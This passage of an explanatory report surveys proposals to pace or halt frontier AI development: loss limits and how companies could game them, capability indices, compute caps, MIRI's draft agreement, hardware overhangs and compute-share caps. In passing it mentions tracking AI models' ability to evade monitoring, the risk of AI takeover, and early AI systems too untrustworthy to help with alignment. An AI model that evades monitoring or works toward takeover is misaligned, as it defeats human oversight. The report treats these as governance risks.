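The choice of text also matters. Loss on a dataset of computer code measures how well a model predicts code, and a company could raise that loss by leaving similar code out of pretraining. It might then teach the model to program during post-training.

### Gaming the number

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of how a company could cheat. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model's loss would be infinite and would never fall to any limit.

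Auditors would notice that, but a milder version might escape them. Suppose a model gives a certain rare token a probability of 1 in 10,000 whenever it should come next. The negative logarithm is 9.2, so if the token appears once in every 300, this adds about 0.03 to the average loss. A company with a limit of 0.70 could then train until the true loss was 0.67. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, this would take

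(0.70 ÷ 0.67)^(1 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 2.4

times the compute.

Larsen and colleagues would therefore have auditors read the training code and data. The auditors might also train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. It may still be unclear what counts as cheating. Switching to a new tokenizer or training a model to predict several tokens at once might raise the model's measured loss, but a company could have good technical reasons for either change.

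### Would a loss limit still help?

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, conclude that a loss limit would be good but "less good than other pacing proposals". In the simple version they assess, companies would train no model with a lower loss than today's models for at least the next few months. This would slow development, and companies could amend the rule as they discovered loopholes. Larsen and colleagues would like the limit much more if it also restricted algorithmic progress, which companies could otherwise accumulate without using.

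They are not very worried that nobody knows what level of loss is dangerous. They think security, alignment and society's preparations are already inadequate, so they would find any limit that slows companies now useful. Someone who wants to halt only when a model comes close to a particular danger would need a much better link between loss and that danger.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, is more critical. He thinks companies could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely weakening the abilities they care about. He prefers caps on compute, which would also restrict research, and calls limits on the capability or riskiness of new models a fundamentally bad way to slow AI. The main argument for loss over raw compute is that better methods cause much of the current acceleration. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal comment that Mowshowitz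 quotes, but was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

Kaplan would track AI's overall capability together with its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others, and keep supporting outside evaluators who audit developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds three measures to Kaplan's: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

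Tracking more measures makes it harder to improve a model unnoticed, but also harder to decide when to stop. If a model's overall capability passes its limit while its ability to evade monitoring stays low, the company will argue that it should be allowed to continue. Negotiators would have to settle in advance whether passing the limit on one measure is enough to trigger a halt.

### How does a capability index work?

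A capability index includes the gains from reinforcement learning because testers run the finished model. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which determines how sharply it separates models near that difficulty. The expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))).

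A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A computer program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. This lets researchers compare two models that were never given the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they were given. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

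The resulting ranking seems fairly robust. *Messier* (2026) applied a simpler statistical model of the same kind to its own collection of test results, and its ranking of 74 AI models broadly matched Epoch AI's. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the scores also explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a more concrete measure.

A single capability score doesn't show what a model is good at. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field, so a halt based on the general index could miss a dangerous biology model. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for fields such as software engineering, mathematics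 and cybersecurity. A cybersecurity index would measure one danger more directly, but a regulator would then need a limit for each field.

### What would a halt based on an index require?

Testers would need a fixed scale. Epoch AI refits its index as new results come in, so a model's score can shift even if nobody has tested that model again. This is harmless in research, but under a legal limit of 155, a model could cross the limit because someone tested a different model. A treaty could freeze the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, but it would still need new tests, because old ones become too easy as models improve. Epoch AI scores a model only if at least four of its results lie between 10 and 90 percent, so a model that got nearly everything right would have no score, just when a halt might be most urgent. New benchmarks are also the hardest to place on the scale, because few models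 do well on them.

The limit would need a margin for error. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a 90 percent range from 151.5 to 158.4. When the index began, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the range covers about a 2.6-fold difference in time horizon. A regulator who wanted to be fairly sure of halting every model above 155 would have to halt some with best estimates well below 155.

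Developers would also have new reasons to mislead testers. Epoch AI worries that developers train their models for particular benchmarks and report only their best results, which makes the models look stronger. Under a halt, developers would want their models to look weaker, so testers would have to run the benchmarks themselves.

They would need access to unreleased models too. When Todd discussed Anthropic's Mythos model in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Epoch AI had published no official score for it, and readers had only outside estimates. Anthropic's own index adapts Epoch AI's method and covers about 300 models, but it is no substitute because most of its hundreds of benchmarks are internal and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

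### Loss and the index compared with training compute

| Measure | Known before training? | What an outsider needs to check it | Link to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Records of chips and hours | Rough, and changes as methods improve |
| Pretraining loss | By forecast, then measured during the run | The model, a shared test text and an audit of the training | Good for pretraining, but leaves out later gains |
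| Capability index | Only by rough forecast | The finished model and many tests | Closest, but averages over different abilities |

Loss forecasts are less certain than compute calculations, but a wrong forecast needn't be dangerous. If loss falls faster than expected, the developer can stop at the next checkpoint, provided the limit is well above the loss at which a pretrained model becomes dangerous. A capability index gives no comparable warning for the model in training, but it could still determine whether the developer may begin its next, larger run.

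Both measures require inspectors to have access to the company and to match the model they test to the training records, and the records to the chips. Otherwise a developer could hand over an old checkpoint with a higher loss. For a rival state, a limit on either measure would therefore be only as reliable as the chip accounting behind it.

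## How would a compute limit be adjusted, and what builds up beneath it?

A fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP permits more capable models every year, because developers keep learning to do more with the same computation. Governments could lower the limit on a schedule, let an expert body revise it, or restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Chips and algorithms that developers aren't allowed to use can build up during a halt, creating an overhang that allows very fast progress if the halt ends. A halt can still gain time, but how much depends mainly on whether it also slows chip production and research.

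### Lowering the limit on a schedule

The simplest rule would cut the limit by a fixed factor every year, so negotiators would have to agree only once. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal also had a falling limit, but it gave no rate.

As with a limit on effective compute, the result depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, which whoever sets the limit would have to guess in advance. Suppose they expect efficiency to grow 3× a year and lower the limit to match, from 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP over three years. If efficiency actually grows 10× a year, a run at the new limit achieves as much as 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP did at the start, so the limit has become 37 times looser. If efficiency grows only 2× a year, the limit has become more than three times stricter than intended.

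The limit on unregistered chips would have to fall too. Scher and colleagues point out that at 3× a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors need to monitor also shrinks threefold each year. It would fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year, two after two and less than one after three. Eventually governments would have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case. A schedule might therefore work for a few years, but not for the decades that MIRI has in mind.

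### Letting a body revise it

Under MIRI's draft agreement, a Coalition Technical Body proposes new thresholds and an Executive Council can veto them. At first the council has two members, the United States and China. In an emergency, the technical body's Director-General can immediately change the training limit, the cluster limit or the research restrictions. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

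To learn what a given amount of compute can now achieve, the technical body would test models that developers train legally under the agreement. It would also look for new ways to improve what old models can do, such as better prompts. But monitored runs are allowed to use only approved methods, so these tests would mostly show what known methods can do. Someone who secretly found a much better method would not submit a model for testing, and runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

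Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus on the council protects the limit from short-term pressure to relax it. But this requirement also makes the limit hard to tighten. If one country's companies were especially good at training small models, its government could let an emergency cut lapse by withholding approval.

The draft also provides for a review conference every three years. If algorithms improved 10× a year, they would become 1,000 times as efficient between conferences, so the limit's effectiveness would depend heavily on the two governments approving cuts to it in the meantime.

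### Restricting the research

The limit would need little adjustment if training methods stopped improving. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much more efficient to train. It also restricts work on training across many unmonitored sites, on manufacturing AI chips and on designing better ones. The technical body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't make AI more capable in general.

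Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in related fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to frontier development. They also cite as precedents a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and a centre founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

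Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary here because steady progress would gradually make the limit ineffective, and a sudden breakthrough could do so without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

A ban on research faces serious objections. It is hard to say which research to ban, since a better way to filter training data could improve both a medical model and a general one. The legal basis is also uncertain in the United States. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the nuclear secrecy law violates free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled the question. Tracking researchers would also give governments a power they could abuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but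 think that letting a private company build superintelligence could concentrate power far more.

The restrictions could also slow AI safety research, which MIRI wants to finish before the halt ends. Safety researchers often need to train models, and a technique that makes a model more reliable can make it more capable too.

Enforcement is another problem. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and that governments may refuse to let inspectors into classified research programmes. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on a new approach to AI.

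AI systems that do research would weaken the restrictions further, because interviews and employment records cover only people. MIRI exempted existing models in 2025 because it saw no clear sign that running them could substantially help create superintelligence. If Cotra is right that AI is dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, an agreement signed now would have to monitor what existing models do as well as what people study.

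### What builds up during a halt?

Suppose governments cap the compute used in training runs for five years but restrict nothing else. Factories keep making chips, and companies use them to serve customers. Researchers keep finding better methods in small experiments but can't use them in large runs. When the cap ends, or when someone breaks it, a developer can combine five years' worth of new chips and new methods in a single run. Abilities that would have appeared gradually might then appear within months, leaving much less time to test each model before the next.

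The size of the jump depends on what else the halt restricts. For illustration, the table assumes that without restrictions, the compute available for training doubles and algorithms become 3× as efficient each year. It also assumes that restrictions on research reduce the yearly efficiency gain to 1.3×.

| Restricted besides training runs | Growth in compute over five years | Growth in efficiency | Combined growth |
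|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32× | 243× | 7,800× |
| Chip production | None | 243× | 243× |
| Research | 32× | 3.7× | 119× |
| Both | None | 3.7× | 3.7× |

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes a similar argument about Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause progress in AI software around 2030 but keep building data centres. Total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

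A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so if the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast. In 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would originally have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start one, and each would be tempted to move first if it suspected another was about to.

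Plan A tries to deter this by putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that if one country broke the deal, the other could quickly destroy its chips. Forethought's biggest doubt is whether a government would do so. It would expect to lose its own data centres in return, and the economic damage would be certain and enormous.

### Does a halt still gain time?

Even with an overhang, a halt can't make a dangerous model arrive earlier than it otherwise would have, as long as the halt doesn't speed up research or chip production. If developers would have built such a model in three years, a five-year halt that everyone obeys delays it by at least two years, even if they catch up instantly afterwards. But if they would have needed eight years, they might still build it in year eight. In that case, the halt would have gained no time and would have replaced five years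 of gradual progress with a sudden jump.

A halt would probably slow the build-up of chips and better algorithms beneath the limit. Companies buy chips partly because they expect better models to earn more money, and researchers need large runs to find out which methods work at scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI time horizons. That result concerns slower growth in compute rather than a cap on single runs, but it suggests that limiting chips would also slow progress in algorithms.

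Governments could also raise the limit gradually. Going from 10^24 FLOP to 5 × 10^26, the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026, would take about nine doublings, or four and a half years with one doubling every six months and tests after each. Plan A includes a gradual release of this kind. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast episode about the plan, countries cap growth at one doubling a year by trading a limited supply of compute permits. But raising the limit in steps doesn't help if the agreement collapses, because governments can then no longer enforce the limit.

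Limiting chip production would help even then. MIRI's draft lets the Executive Council cap yearly production at a level that replaces old chips and allows modest growth, but only if the United States and China both agree. Scher and colleagues also considered getting rid of existing chips and the factories that make them, so that a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because everyone would lose the benefits of running today's models.

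Forethought leans towards freezing hardware first and letting software advance slowly. Governments can easily add chips later, but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they have built. But better software is likely to leak to secret projects. It would also make a compute limit less effective, so this plan would need some other way to control how fast capabilities grow.

How much the overhang matters also depends on how dangerous AI would be without a halt. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times faster can't make things much worse. But if the risk is only 10 percent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, stockpiled chips could create a new danger.

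### Would governments resume in a worse position?

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume from a worse position. Leicht's earlier post *Threading the Needle* called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a critical reply, summarises Leicht's concern that a halt could put today's advantages at risk, namely little compute overhang, competition among several developers, and liberal democracies' control of the chip supply. The reply objects that Leicht treats a pause like a fresh draw from a fixed set of possible futures, when a government that used the time well could improve its position.

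Leicht is more open to pacing, which means slowing AI down or speeding it up depending on how well society can cope. But Leicht says nobody has worked out what this would involve and many proposed mechanisms are flawed. Leicht still expects governments to try pacing, and worries that they will choose a bad version if nobody prepares a better one.

Barnett's August 2026 analysis suggests that waiting could also leave governments in a worse position. It describes 15 ways they could lose the ability to restrain AI and classifies each by how hard it would be to reverse.

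| Could governments reverse it? | Loss |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new approaches to AI and gains from inference; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can run and copy itself without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many small clusters; failed research restrictions; dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
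| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspections; a lack of deterrence and enforcement |

All five losses in the first row involve knowledge or software, which nobody can reliably take back once others have copied it, so a body that tightens the limit only after these losses happen would act too late. Some losses also lead to others. For example, if research restrictions fail, algorithms improve and developers get better at training across small sites.

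Dependence on AI is a slower danger. As businesses, armies and ordinary people come to rely on AI, more of them will oppose restrictions on it. Exempting existing models from a halt would reduce that opposition.

Barnett recommends that governments find out where AI chips are, keep chip production concentrated, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and require companies to report dangerous capabilities. These steps fall well short of a halt, but they would leave governments better able to slow AI down later. That makes them useful even to someone who agrees with Leicht that a halt would be a mistake today.

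### Capping a share of company compute

A limit on single training runs does not restrict most of a company's research. At 40 percent utilisation, a company with a million H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in 42 minutes, or about 1,000 such runs in a month. It could use them to test new methods, then apply the best ones as soon as the limit rose. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls the resulting stock of unused methods a "software overhang". These methods would allow a burst of progress later, and they could leak to rivals or be stolen in the meantime.

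The AI Futures Project would rather limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. With a 15 percent cap, the same company could use 150,000 of its chips for this purpose. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips could still perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a month, enough to train a very large model, but the company would have fewer chips left for experiments. The two limits work well together because one restricts the size of each run and the other restricts research as a whole.

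*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also favours a hard cap on companies' internal research compute. It argues that six-month pauses in training and bans on new data centres would have significant downsides.

#### The August options

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to pace AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, responded with four options for the United States:

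- The government could temporarily stop companies from improving their best models, for example by making them spend all their compute on serving customers.
- Companies could have to spend at least, say, 70 percent of their compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research, which would leave 5 percent for everything else. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research, so that auditors need not decide whether each project is really about safety. The government would adjust the shares using a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.
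- Companies could use AI for their own AI research only if the model had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- Outside assessors could enforce a maximum level of risk, such as less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

Lifland and colleagues consider the risk limit the best of these if assessors apply it well, because companies could move faster when they had good evidence of safety. But it depends on subjective judgements. The level of the limit also matters, since a 1 percent risk every month adds up to about 11 percent over a year.

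#### The November proposal

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes starting with audited disclosure. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. It would then convert the different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs into work that improves capabilities and work that doesn't. Training, experiments and data generation would count as capabilities work, as would safety research that also made models more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, after an independent auditor checked them.

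The next step would be to cap the capabilities share. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more lasting arrangement, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

The estimate assumes that companies start on time and keep to the cap. It also depends on how much research slows when it has less compute. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company without a cap, capabilities research takes 64 percent of compute, so a 15 percent cap would cut that share by about three-quarters. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. If progress fell to half its previous speed, a year's worth would take two years, which is one way to get a one-year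 delay.

A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities also allows more capabilities compute as companies grow. If the company in the example doubled its total compute every year, its capabilities compute would return to the original amount in just over two years. A longer slowdown would need a cap on the absolute amount of capabilities compute, or a capped share that kept falling.

Companies could also cheat by labelling capabilities research as something else or by using chips outside the audited system. In the website version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) say their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, one that reported a 15 percent share might really be using 21 percent.

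### What would end a halt?

A compute limit defines when developers must stop but not when they may continue. MIRI's draft agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have spent years solving problems in AI alignment and broadly agree that their methods would work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to develop AI. They might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power.

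It is unclear how anyone would confirm that the alignment methods work. During the halt, researchers could study only existing models and new ones below the limit, and a method that works on those might fail on a superintelligence. Some AI companies hope that more capable AI will do much of the alignment research, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an "irresponsible gamble". Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to help, and stronger systems would be more dangerous. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

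The United States and China would both have to agree to lift the limit, so either could keep it in place indefinitely. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. To avoid those terms, it might cheat instead of leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

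If the halt had an expiry date, people who want to continue it would have to persuade both governments to renew it, perhaps before anyone had solved the safety problem. Otherwise, the halt would stay in place until people who want to resume development persuaded both governments that it is safe.

Others would tie the end of a pause to diplomacy. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while their government seeks a deal with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. In the post Lifland was answering, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

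A halt might also end because leaders lose confidence in it. Scher and colleagues warn that governments may have to weigh the risk that a secret project will build superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.
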